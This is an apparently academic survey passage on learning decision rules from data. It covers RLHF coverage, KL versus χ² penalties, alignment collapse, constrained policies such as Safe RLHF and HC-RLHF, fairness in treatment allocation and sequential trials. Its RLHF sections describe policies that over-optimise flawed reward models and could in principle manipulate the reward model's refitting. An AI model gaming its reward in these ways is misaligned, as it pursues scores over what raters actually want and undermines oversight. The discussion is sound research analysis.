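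Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, applied the same idea to preference data. They assumed the Bradley–Terry model and a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Maximum likelihood then estimates the reward accurately in the directions that the compared pairs cover. But for any number $n$ of comparisons, there are problems where the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1. If the method instead discounts responses that the data represent poorly, regret falls like $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided the data cover the best policy.

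### What the KL penalty guarantees

Language-model developers rarely compute such margins and rely on the KL penalty. This penalty rules out any response that the reference policy never produces, because the divergence would be infinite. For all other responses, the penalty depends on the average *logarithm* of the weight, whereas the possible damage from reward errors depends on the weight itself. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is $\epsilon$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average error on the new policy's responses to $\epsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$. Suppose a policy moves 10% of its probability to a response that the reference policy produces once in a million times. The KL divergence is only about 1.06, but $C(\pi)$ is about 10,000, so the average error could be 100 times $\epsilon$.

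Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore penalise $C(\pi)$ directly, which amounts to a $\chi^2$ penalty. Their method, *χPO*, differs from DPO only in replacing $\log\rho$ with $\rho+\log\rho$, where $\rho=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. With the χPO penalty, the limit is of order $1+R/\beta$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the two limits are about 22,000 and 11.

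They give an example with four responses and two possible reward functions. In the version here, there are 100 comparisons. Response A has a true reward of 0.5, B has 1, and C and D have 0. The alternative reward function swaps B and C. The reference policy writes B and C only 0.5% of the time each, so there is a 13% chance that neither appears in the data. The two reward functions then fit equally well, and training may use the wrong one. With $\beta=0.1$, this has the following effect:

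| | Reference policy | KL penalty | χPO penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 50% | 40% | 93% |
| Probability of C | 0.5% | 60% | 3% |
| Average true reward | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

No method could find B from these data, but a good one should at least find A. The KL penalty also lowers the probability of A, although A appears throughout the data and usually wins. Developers have seen DPO lower the probability of preferred responses, and Huang and colleagues suggest this effect as one explanation. A different $\beta$ would help in this example, where the KL policy reaches about 0.42 when $\beta$ is near 0.22. Huang and colleagues show with a more complex example that sometimes no value of $\beta$ works well.

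Their guarantee for χPO compares the learned policy with any policy $\pi$. For a class of $N$ policies, with a suitable $\beta$, the loss in average reward is at most of order

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $V_{\max}$ limits the differences in implicit reward. As in Jin and colleagues' bound, only the policy competed against needs coverage. For DPO, the corresponding bound involves the worst-covered policy in the class. The factor $e^{2R}$ comes from Bradley–Terry, because raters almost always agree about large reward gaps and so reveal little about their size. At $R=3$ it is already about 400. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C(\pi)$, which developers do not know in advance.

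Kallus is less worried about coverage. He points out that coverage is automatic if the data come from the reference policy and the target is the best policy within a KL budget of that policy. His claim is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result because it concerns whether unlimited data would determine the target. His error bound for limited data assumes that every response the reference policy can produce has at least some minimum probability. In the 200-token example, that minimum would have to be below one in a billion, because even the most likely response is less probable than that.

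More recent theory also takes the penalised objective as the target. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) reports that the number of samples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 100 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. But this result and the one in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) still require the data to cover the target policy. A smaller $\beta$ moves that policy further from the reference policy and makes coverage worse. The guarantee also applies to reward minus the penalty, so it is most useful to a developer who wants the model to stay close to the reference policy for its own sake.

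Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a one-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline, averaged over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
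| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual settings for DPO, shown in the first row, the difference between DPO and χPO is within the margin of error. The same value of $\beta$ also does not restrain both methods equally, because χPO stayed much closer to the reference policy. The experiment is good evidence that χPO tolerates poor settings, but it does not show that χPO beats a well-tuned DPO.

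Coverage of one policy is no longer enough if preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry. The goal might then be a policy that no other policy beats, as in Nash learning from human feedback. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data cover such a policy well, yet every method has an error of at least 1/8 in one of them, however large the dataset. To know that a policy is unbeaten, a developer must know how it performs against every rival, including those the data leave out.

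### Overlap between features

These coefficients are too pessimistic because they treat every text as unrelated to every other. A reward model can score a new response if it has learned how raters react to features such as accuracy, length and tone. According to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, this requires that the features capture everything about the texts that affects the reward, and that every combination of features, in the prompt and both responses, has some chance of appearing. They call the second condition *latent positivity*.

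Latent positivity is a much weaker condition than overlap between texts, but it is still hard to satisfy. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible combinations for one response and over a million for a pair. If each feature adds a fixed amount to the reward, the data need to cover far fewer combinations. But the effect of a feature often depends on the prompt. For example, readers want more concision in a summary than in a story.

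The method fails when features always occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that complete answers are rarely short. If every complete answer in a dataset is long, it is impossible to tell from the labels whether raters liked the completeness or the length. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores will still predict new labels from the same source well. Training with that model can then produce long, incomplete answers, which no rater has seen.

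Strong correlation causes a milder version of the same problem. In a linear regression on two features, a correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the data needed to learn each effect by $1/(1-\rho^2)$. For truthfulness and instruction-following in UltraFeedback, where the correlation is 0.63, the factor is 1.7. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 5.3, and at 1 no amount of data is enough. Developers also do not know the full list of features. A reward model has to learn them from the same texts, and may learn formatting or length instead of the quality that raters cared about. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend producing the missing combinations, for example by asking for answers that are both complete and short, and having people rate them.

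### Collecting new ratings

Medical researchers can rarely fill such gaps quickly. Even RECOVERY, a fast trial, had to follow each patient for 28 days. An AI laboratory can sample responses from its newest model and have people rate them within days, so poor coverage is much less of an obstacle than in medicine.

In the four-response example, the model trained with a KL penalty writes C 60% of the time. If raters then compared C with A 100 times, the results would favour the correct reward function about 99% of the time. Because only two reward functions are possible, this would also show that B is best, even though nobody had rated B. A real reward model can be wrong in many more ways, but over-optimisation at least produces the responses whose ratings would expose the error.

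Huang and colleagues cite three papers from 2024 as evidence that fresh feedback reduces over-optimisation, but warn that collecting it is costly and often impractical. In theory, offline DPO should also do worse because its loss covers only recorded responses, so nothing directly limits the probability it gives to others. PPO, by contrast, calculates its KL penalty on new responses from the model in training. Gopalan and colleagues describe a counterexample by Song and colleagues (2024) in which a nearly correct implicit reward belongs to a policy far from the reference policy, but note that DPO might never select that policy. Their own three-response example shows that DPO can also fail when the reference policy covers every response equally, so better coverage would not prevent every failure.

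Collecting data in rounds complicates the statistics because each round's propensities depend on earlier results, as they do in trials that shift patients towards the more promising treatment. Zhan and colleagues (2021) and Bibaut and colleagues (2021) studied policy learning from such data. Jin and colleagues report that the regret bounds in both papers are of order $\sqrt{v/n^{1-\lambda}}$ if every action's propensity in round $t$ stays above a multiple of $t^{-\lambda}$. With $\lambda=0.5$ and 10,000 records, this is ten times the bound for constant propensities. Jin and colleagues need such a condition only for the best policy's actions. If sampling abandons bad actions but keeps trying the best ones, their bound has the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate, up to logarithmic factors. If early bad luck causes sampling to abandon the best action, later rounds will not correct the mistake.

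The danger is smaller for a KL-penalised policy, because the penalty keeps every response's probability above a fixed fraction of its reference probability. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* reports that the developer can then sample from the current best policy, with no deliberate exploration, and total regret over $T$ rounds can grow like $\log T$, compared with $\sqrt T$ for the ordinary objective. For text, though, the fraction may be so small that a response practically never appears.

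Fresh ratings can also fail to correct the reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies training that alternates between updating the policy and refitting the reward model to the new policy's responses. In the paper's simulations, the policy first approached the best behaviour and then drifted towards responses that the reward model overrated. This *alignment collapse* was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true utility. Such a model cannot be accurate for all responses, so fitting it to the latest ones can make it overrate others, and the next policy update then moves towards those. Larger reward models substantially reduced the problem.

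Gauthier and colleagues trace the collapse to a term that standard training leaves out, the effect of today's responses on tomorrow's reward model. Their exact correction is hard to compute, and it has a weakness. It maximises the score from the *refitted* reward model, so a policy could in principle gain by producing data that inflate that score. Their practical version avoids this by looking at each response separately. If $r$ is the learned reward, $u$ the true utility and $\phi$ the reward model's parameters, it adds a multiple of

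$$-(r-u)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$$

to the reward. This penalises overrated responses, especially those whose scores would change most in refitting. Since $u$ is unknown, a *lookahead* version estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions changed between its last two updates. A response whose score has just fallen was probably overrated.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama 3.2 1B, with another language model in place of human raters. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the version that uses $u$ won 440 comparisons with standard iterative training and lost 256. Unlike standard training, however, this version consulted the simulated rater when choosing which responses to train on, so part of its advantage may come from the extra information. The lookahead version, which a developer could use in practice,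 won 242 and lost 201, with 374 ties. They report a one-sided p-value of 0.029 for this result, but a two-sided test gives 0.057. For now, a larger reward model looks like the better-supported precaution.

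## Limits on cost, harm and unequal treatment

A rule with high average welfare can still be unacceptable because it costs too much, harms too many people or treats some groups worse than others. Decision makers therefore often maximise welfare subject to limits.

Some limits are known before anyone sees the data. For example, a law may forbid the use of race, or an agency may want a single income cut-off. Such limits only make the policy class smaller, so the EWM guarantee still applies. However, Kitagawa and colleagues showed that most surrogate losses can lead to the wrong rule when the policy class is restricted.

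Other limits apply to averages that analysts have to estimate, such as a programme's cost per person, the rate at which a drug harms patients, or the gap between two groups. Analysts then have to use the data to work out which rules are permitted, as well as which permitted rule is best.

### Benefit per dollar

Let $b(x)$ be the average benefit of treating a person of kind $x$, $c(x)$ the average cost, and $k$ the budget per member of the population. If all three are known, the problem is

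$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E\big[b(X)\,\pi(X)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E\big[c(X)\,\pi(X)\big]\le k,$$

where $\pi(x)$ is 1 for people the rule treats and 0 for the rest. Put a price $\lambda\ge0$ on each dollar, and let $\pi^*$ treat everyone whose benefit exceeds the price of their treatment, $b(x)>\lambda c(x)$. Among people with a positive cost, this means treating those with $b(x)/c(x)>\lambda$. The rule therefore treats people in order of benefit per dollar, and $\lambda$ is the ratio at which the money runs out.

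No other rule within the budget does better. For every $x$, $\pi^*$ makes $(b-\lambda c)\pi$ as large as possible, so for any other permitted rule $\pi$

$$\mathbb E[b\pi^*]-\mathbb E[b\pi]\;\ge\;\lambda\big(\mathbb E[c\pi^*]-\mathbb E[c\pi]\big)\;\ge\;0.$$

The last step holds because $\pi^*$ spends the whole budget and $\pi$ spends no more. If money is left after treating everyone who benefits, $\lambda$ is zero.

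Sun (2024), in *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints*, illustrates the rule with figures from an experiment in which Oregon used a lottery to offer low-income adults Medicaid, an American public health insurance program. The benefit is the increase in the share of people who report good health. The cost is measured relative to the current eligibility policy, and a new policy may cost no more than the current one, so $k=0$.

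| Children in household | Share of sample | Benefit (points) | Extra cost per person (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 3.1 | $651 (138) |
| One | 17% | 10.3 | $348 (247) |
| Two or more | 26% | 1.5 | −$275 (150) |

If eligibility could depend only on the number of children, people with two or more would come first, because covering them brings a benefit and saves money. People with one child would come next, at a cost of about $3,400 for each additional person in good health. Covering childless people would cost about $21,000 for the same gain. Covering everyone with children would save $12 per member of the population, enough to cover about 3% of childless people.

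Kitagawa and Tetenov rationed a limited number of places at random among those eligible. Sun points out that this uses money less efficiently than taking each person's cost into account. But a rule based on benefit per dollar can be too complicated for a public programme. If the government wants income cut-offs instead, there is generally no formula for the best rule, and the government has to use EWM to search for it.

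### When the cost is an estimate

The $12 saving has a standard error of about $58, so the true figure could easily be an overrun. If the government also spends the $12, the estimated cost is zero, and the true cost is about as likely to be above the budget as below it. A larger sample would reduce the likely size of an overrun but leave its probability near one half.

Sun describes a case where a plug-in rule, which treats estimated costs as exact, either overspends or denies people a benefit the budget could cover. Everyone benefits from a programme, people with incomes below a cut-off are eligible, and those in one income range cost nothing to include. The best cut-off is at the top of this range, where the programme costs exactly the budget. In about half of all samples, the estimated cost at this point is slightly too low, so the rule sets the cut-off higher and overspends. In the other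 half, it is slightly too high, so the rule sets the cut-off below the range and denies the benefit to everyone in it. More data reduce the overspending but not this loss of benefit.

Some programmes have no net cost. Sun cites a review of 133 American programmes by Hendren and Sprung-Keyser, who estimated that 14 paid for themselves, for example by raising earnings and therefore tax revenue.

Sun also proves that no method can guarantee both staying within the budget and achieving nearly the highest permitted welfare for every population in a realistically broad set, though an analyst can have either guarantee alone. Take the population with the free income range, and a second one where costs are very slightly higher. The best rule for the first is over budget in the second, but a sample cannot reliably tell the two populations apart. Any method that usually finds this rule in the first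 population will therefore often choose it in the second as well.

Sun therefore offers two alternatives. One considers only rules whose estimated cost is below the budget by a multiple of its standard error. The multiple is large enough that, in big samples, the chance of letting through any rule that is over budget is at most 5%. In an earlier version of the paper, Sun (2021) calls this the *mistake-controlling rule*. The other, the *trade-off rule*, allows overspending at a fixed price $\bar\lambda$ and maximises

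$$\hat W(\pi)-\bar\lambda\,\max\big(\hat B(\pi)-k,\,0\big),$$

where $\hat W$ and $\hat B$ are the estimated benefit and cost. In large samples its welfare is at least that of the best rule within the budget, and the overspending is at most the extra welfare divided by $\bar\lambda$. For Medicaid, Sun sets the price at one additional person in good health per $60,000.

In a simulation, Sun treated the 10,135 people in the Oregon data as the whole population and drew 500 samples of the same size from them. The rules were income cut-offs that could vary with the number of children. The best permitted rule raised the share of people in good health by 3.8 percentage points.

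| Rule | Samples in which it was over budget | Average loss of benefit | Average extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 35.4% | 6% | −$3 |
| Mistake-controlling | 8.0% | 60% | −$57 |
| Trade-off | 79.6% | −2% | $105 |

The mistake-controlling rule achieved less than half of the possible benefit and still broke the limit more often than the intended 5%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference across 500 samples, so even 10,135 people may be too few for the large-sample guarantee to hold. The trade-off rule also failed to meet its guarantee. At $60,000 per person in good health, overspending by $105 should bring a gain of at least 0.18 points over the best permitted rule, but the gain was only about 0.08 points.

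### Benefits and risks of a drug

Doctors face the same problem when a more effective treatment is also more dangerous. If $c(x)$ is the additional risk of a side effect, the best rule again gives the treatment when $b(x)>\lambda c(x)$, where $\lambda$ is the benefit needed to justify one more case of harm. Wang, Fu and Zeng (2018) developed methods for learning such rules and applied them to a randomised trial of insulin treatments for type 2 diabetes. They aimed to control blood sugar as well as possible while limiting the average rate of hypoglycaemia, in which blood sugar falls too low.

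A limit on average risk can still leave some patients at high risk. Suppose the limit is 5%, and a rule exposes 90% of patients to a 2% risk and the other 10% to a 30% risk. The average risk is 4.8%, so the rule meets the limit. A doctor could prevent this by also setting a maximum risk for each patient, but individual risks are harder to estimate than an average.

### A separate cost model for language models

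*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to language models. Ordinary RLHF asks raters for one overall preference, so they have to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers first labelled each response as safe or harmful, and a response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement between crowdworkers was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, compared with 61.7% for a single overall preference.

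The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model $r$. The other labels train a *cost model* $C$. If $a_1$ is the more harmful of two responses, and $s_i$ is $+1$ for a response labelled harmful and $-1$ for a safe one, the loss for the pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,a_1)-C(x,a_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(x,a_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(x,a_2)\big).$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which does not change if every cost rises by 5. But that rise could move the average cost from −3, which meets a limit of zero, to 2, which does not. So comparisons can show which of two responses is more harmful, but not whether either is harmful.

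The other two terms use the safety labels to fix the zero point. On their own, they would make $C$ the log-odds that a crowdworker labels the response harmful. A cost of zero would then mean a 50% chance of that label, and a cost of −4 about a 2% chance, so an average cost of zero is a lenient limit.

Ideally, no response would have a positive cost. Because it is hard to guarantee this for every possible response, Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

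$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E\big[r(x,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E\big[C(x,a)\big]+d\le0,$$

where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. Training maximises $r-\lambda C$ and keeps adjusting $\lambda$, the *Lagrange multiplier*. It raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, a small model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and ran three rounds of data collection and training. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that produced harmful answers and added those prompts to the training set, so the constraint was not the only cause of the improvement.

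Dai and colleagues also compared their method with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and report that none balanced the two goals as well. This is probably because a good weight is hard to find. With a KL penalty and a model that can represent any policy, the best policy under the limit is also the best policy for $r-\lambda C$ at one fixed $\lambda$. Adjusting the multiplier finds that $\lambda$ automatically but does not make better policies available.

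### Rare and severe harm

A limit on average cost has the same weakness as a limit on average side effects. If 98% of a model's responses have a cost of −1 and 2% have a cost of 40, the average is −0.18, and the model meets a limit of zero. Very safe answers to ordinary questions can offset dangerous answers to a few others. Limiting the share of harmful responses prevents this, but then an insult counts as much as instructions for making a weapon.

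Other methods constrain the whole distribution of costs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one, called RAD, that replaces the limit on average cost with a dominance constraint. In its strictest form, a dominance constraint requires the new model to be no more likely than a comparison model to exceed any given level of cost. Extra safety on ordinary questions then could not offset additional severe harm.

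But such a constraint works only if the cost model identifies severe cases, which may be almost absent from the ratings. Checking the result directly would also take many labels. To be 95% confident that a certain kind of harm occurs in fewer than one response per million, a developer would need about three million rated responses without a single case.

### Testing a limit on new responses

Checking a more common harm is practical. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of a model's responses are harmful, and people rate 5,000 responses. If the true rate were exactly 2%, the number of harmful responses would average 100, with a standard deviation of

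$$\sqrt{5000\times0.02\times0.98}\approx9.9.$$

If the true rate of harmful responses were 2%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing 83 or fewer in a sample of 5,000. The developer can therefore claim to have met the 2% limit if at most 83 responses are harmful, an observed rate of 1.66%. Requiring only an observed rate below 2% would repeat the plug-in mistake of treating an estimate as the true value, and a model with a true rate of 2% would pass about half the time.

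The stricter test also rejects some acceptable models. A model with a true rate of 1.5% would pass about 84% of the time, but one with a true rate of 1.9% would pass only about 12% of the time. Repeated testing weakens the guarantee too. If a developer tests 20 versions that each have a true rate of 2%, the chance that at least one will pass is about 60%.

The labels must also be accurate. If raters wrongly flag 1% of safe responses, the observed rate of unsafe responses rises by almost one percentage point. The most broadly trained cost model in the *Safe RLHF* paper agreed with the safety labels 86% of the time, so it could not replace human raters in this test.

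Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build a held-out test into training. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some of the prompts and trains on the rest under a tightened limit,

$$\text{average cost}+K\times\text{standard deviation of cost}\;\le\;\tau,$$

where $K$ depends on the confidence level and the sample sizes. The tightening makes the trained model more likely to pass the final test, which computes an upper confidence bound on its average cost from the prompts set aside. If the bound is too high, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a model that breaks the limit is at most $\delta$, a figure the developer chooses. The proof assumes that the average cost in the test sample is normally distributed, and that prompts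 in use come from the same population.

They checked this with a small model and $\delta=10\%$. In 30 trials with 1,000 training examples each, every model passed the test and none broke the limit. Thirty trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, so this is only just enough evidence for the claim. They also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF once at each of five limits. Both methods met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met those of −9 and −12. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and more harmless in 46 and less harmless in 29.

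The guarantee applies only to the learned cost, so it is weaker than it appears. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, leaving out the safety-label terms that Dai and colleagues had used to set the zero point. A limit of 0 or −9 therefore doesn't correspond to a definite level of harm, and the method could certify a harmful model with high confidence. The written algorithm also compares the final bound with zero instead of $\tau$, so the test as described is too lenient when the limit is negative. A developer could avoid both problems by having people label a fresh sample of the trained model's responses as harmful or safe, as in the example with 5,000 ratings.

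### Protecting a second group of raters

A developer may also want to serve one group of people without letting another fall below some minimum. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study this problem with a fixed set of comparisons that both groups have labelled. If $r_1$ is the first group's reward and $r_2$ is the protected group's, they solve

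$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_\pi[r_1]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_\pi[r_2]\ge J_{\min}.$$

Unlike max-min training, this protects a group chosen in advance and leaves the developer to set the minimum. For a given multiplier, the solution is the usual reweighting of the reference policy:

$$\pi_\lambda(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,a)+\lambda r_2(x,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

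Raising $\lambda$ never lowers the protected group's average reward, so a one-dimensional search finds the value that just meets the minimum.

The rewards are estimates, so Latham and Moharrami also give a cautious version. If the learned version of $r_2$ is off by at most $\varepsilon_2$, requiring a learned average of at least $J_{\min}+\varepsilon_2$ ensures that the true average is at least $J_{\min}$. Write $\varepsilon_1$ for the largest error in $r_1$ and $\Lambda$ for an upper limit on the multiplier. With an exact search, the loss in the objective is then at most

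$$\frac{\varepsilon_1^2}{2\beta}+2\Lambda\,\varepsilon_2 .$$

Both errors shrink as the number of comparisons grows, so the policy approaches the best permitted one and meets the minimum with high probability.

Sun's impossibility result does not apply here because a language model can randomise between responses, and Latham and Moharrami assume that some policy exceeds the minimum by a clear margin. Tightening the limit slightly therefore makes the best permitted policy only slightly worse, whereas with income cut-offs it can exclude the best rule and leave only much worse ones. Their guarantee requires linear rewards with known features and good coverage, and it is weak if the margin is small.

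The zero-point problem remains, but Latham and Moharrami note that a *relative* minimum avoids it, because any constant cancels:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r_2]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_2]\ge\Delta_{\min}.$$

Comparisons can therefore support a guarantee that the protected group will be no worse off than with the reference model. This is useful if the reference model is already acceptable, but it may not be. Alpaca-7B, for example, gave harmful answers more than half the time in the Safe RLHF evaluation.

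Latham and Moharrami tested their method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They maximised safety while requiring at least 70% of the available improvement in helpfulness. On about 74,000 training examples, the helpfulness score rose from −0.887 to −0.648, just short of the required −0.647. On about 7,000 test examples, it was −0.629, which met the requirement. The policy only chose between two recorded responses to each prompt, and the scores came from learned reward models. The experiment therefore shows that the method can meet an estimated limit, but it did not test whether people would find the answers safer or more helpful.

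### Fair access and fair results

A limit on the gap between groups has the same mathematical form as a budget. Sun gives the example of COMPAS, software that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A replacement rule might follow COMPAS's predictions as closely as possible while wrongly labelling black and white defendants as high-risk at equal rates. The gap between those rates depends on who later reoffends, so analysts have to estimate it, and the true gap may well not be zero even when the estimate is.

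Bearth and colleagues distinguish *action fairness*, which requires people in different groups to have the same chance of each treatment, from *value fairness*, which concerns how the resulting outcomes are distributed. The two can conflict. In their example, women gain more from vocational training and men from computer courses, so giving each person the more useful programme would send all the women to one and all the men to the other. Removing sex from the rule would not equalise their chances if other characteristics it uses, such as previous occupation, are correlated with sex.

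Bearth and colleagues aim for action fairness and also want a rule that people can understand. Their method has three steps:

1. Transform the characteristics the rule may use so that they no longer depend on the sensitive attribute. One way is to replace each person's earnings with their rank within their own group.
2. Learn a *policy tree*, a short series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a treatment, from the transformed data.
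3. Translate the tree's cut-offs back into the original units, so that people can read the rule in terms of earnings or age.

If people are ranked within each group, a cut-off at the 40th percentile might be 50,000 francs for men and 40,000 for women. The final rule may therefore have to use a person's group to give the groups equal access.

Bearth and colleagues applied the method to Swiss administrative data on unemployed people and the programmes that might help them find work. They report that allocation became substantially fairer with only a small fall in average employment. Some people gained and others lost, mainly within the group with weaker ties to the labour market.

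Viviano and Bradic, in *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020), put welfare before fairness. They consider only *Pareto-optimal* rules, meaning that no other permitted rule would make one group better off without making another worse off. Among these they choose the least unfair, by whatever measure the decision maker prefers. Here is an invented example with two groups, where unfairness is the gap in average benefit:

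| Rule | Benefit to group 1 | Benefit to group 2 | Gap | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| B | 8 | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | No |
| D | 4 | 7 | 3 | Yes |

Viviano and Bradic's method selects B. A strict requirement of equal benefits would lead to C, although both groups do better under B. Their method also doesn't require deciding in advance how much weight to give each group's welfare. Bearth and colleagues, by contrast, accept a loss for a group if it makes access more equal.

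Viviano and Bradic find the Pareto-optimal rules by maximising weighted sums of the groups' welfare. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026), which balances action fairness against outcome fairness, warns that weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal choices. Suppose three rules give two groups benefits of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With weights that add up to 1, the third rule always scores 4 and one of the others always scores at least 5, so no weighting selects the third. This matters less for language models, which can randomise. Using each of the first two rules half the time gives each group 5 on average, compared with 4 under the third rule.

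Efficiency can also conflict with a ban on using group membership. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) shows that, under certain assumptions about the decision makers' goals, Pareto-efficient policies use a separate threshold for each group. A law that forbids separate thresholds may therefore make both groups worse off.

### What rating data leave out

These fairness methods require each person's group membership. A Swiss employment office records a jobseeker's sex and age, but a preference dataset often contains only a prompt, two responses and a label. Latham and Moharrami's method requires labels from an identified group, and Brodkey and colleagues' method requires group membership in training and when the model answers users. Inferring a user's group from the prompt would add errors, and some users would object.

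Value fairness also requires an outcome for the person affected, who may not be the rater. Suppose a recruiter asks a chatbot to summarise job applications. The recruiter can rate the summaries for clarity and length, but older applicants are harmed if the summaries undersell them. To measure this harm, a developer would need each applicant's age, a measure of how well they would do the job, and the recruiter's decision, none of which more ratings from recruiters would supply.

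Developers can check action fairness more easily, because they can write the prompts themselves. They can submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's stated age, and compare the results. For a yes-or-no result, such as whether the model recommends an interview, 5,000 versions with each age would give the estimated gap a standard error of at most one percentage point. This is a randomised experiment, and it needs no personal data about users. But it covers only the attributes and tasks the developer thought to test, and equal recommendations do not guarantee equal outcomes for the applicants.

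## Decisions made in sequence

The rules discussed so far make one decision per case. A doctor treating a chronic illness makes several, and a chatbot usually replies more than once in a conversation. In these cases, the option that looks best at the first step can be the wrong choice because it affects how well later steps work.

Suppose drug A cures 50% of patients and its follow-up treatment cures 30% of the rest. Drug B cures only 40%, but its follow-up cures 60% of the rest. A doctor who looked only at the first results would choose A, even though A and its follow-up together cure $0.5+0.5\times0.3$, or 65%, of patients, while B and its follow-up cure $0.4+0.6\times0.6$, or 76%.

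Waiting for the final outcome does not always solve the problem. Suppose a trial has two follow-ups, C and D, and tosses a coin to decide which one each uncured patient gets:

| First drug | Cured at once | C cures, of the rest | D cures, of the rest | Cured in the trial | Cured with the best follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 10% | 60% | 65% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 58% | 76% |

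A still looks better in the trial, by 60% to 58%, because half of the uncured patients on B got a follow-up that does nothing for them. To value a first step correctly, an analyst has to assume that the best later steps follow it.

### Trials that randomise more than once

A *dynamic treatment regime* is a sequence of rules, $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T)$, one for each stage. Each rule takes the patient's history $H_t$, which includes earlier treatments and their results, and returns the next treatment. An example is "Start with B, and give C to anyone B does not cure."

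Learning a regime from records requires *sequential randomisation*, which means that among patients with the same history, the treatment at each stage must be unrelated to their potential outcomes. This is unconfoundedness applied to every stage, and overlap must hold throughout as well. Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues (2012), in *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, point out that nobody can verify sequential randomisation from observational records.

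A *sequential multiple assignment randomised trial* (SMART) satisfies the condition by design, because it randomises patients at each stage. According to *Multilevel Primary Aim Analyses of Clustered SMARTs* (2025), the most common layout is probably the one in the drug example, which re-randomises only patients who have not responded to the first treatment. *Interim Analysis in Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials for Survival Outcomes* (2025) describes a larger design, in which responders get one of two maintenance treatments and everyone else gets one of two salvage treatments. That trial also has two initial treatments, so it can compare eight regimes.

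The review *Improving the efficacy and effectiveness of evidence-based psychosocial interventions for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* describes a SMART that compared treatments for children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Children started the school year with either a low dose of stimulant medication or behaviour therapy, which consisted of eight training sessions for parents and a daily report card at school. If teachers reported that a child was still struggling in class, researchers randomised the child again, to get either more of the same treatment or the other treatment as well. Sequences that began with behaviour therapy reduced discipline referrals and disruptive behaviour in class the most. Starting with behaviour therapy also cost less over the school year.

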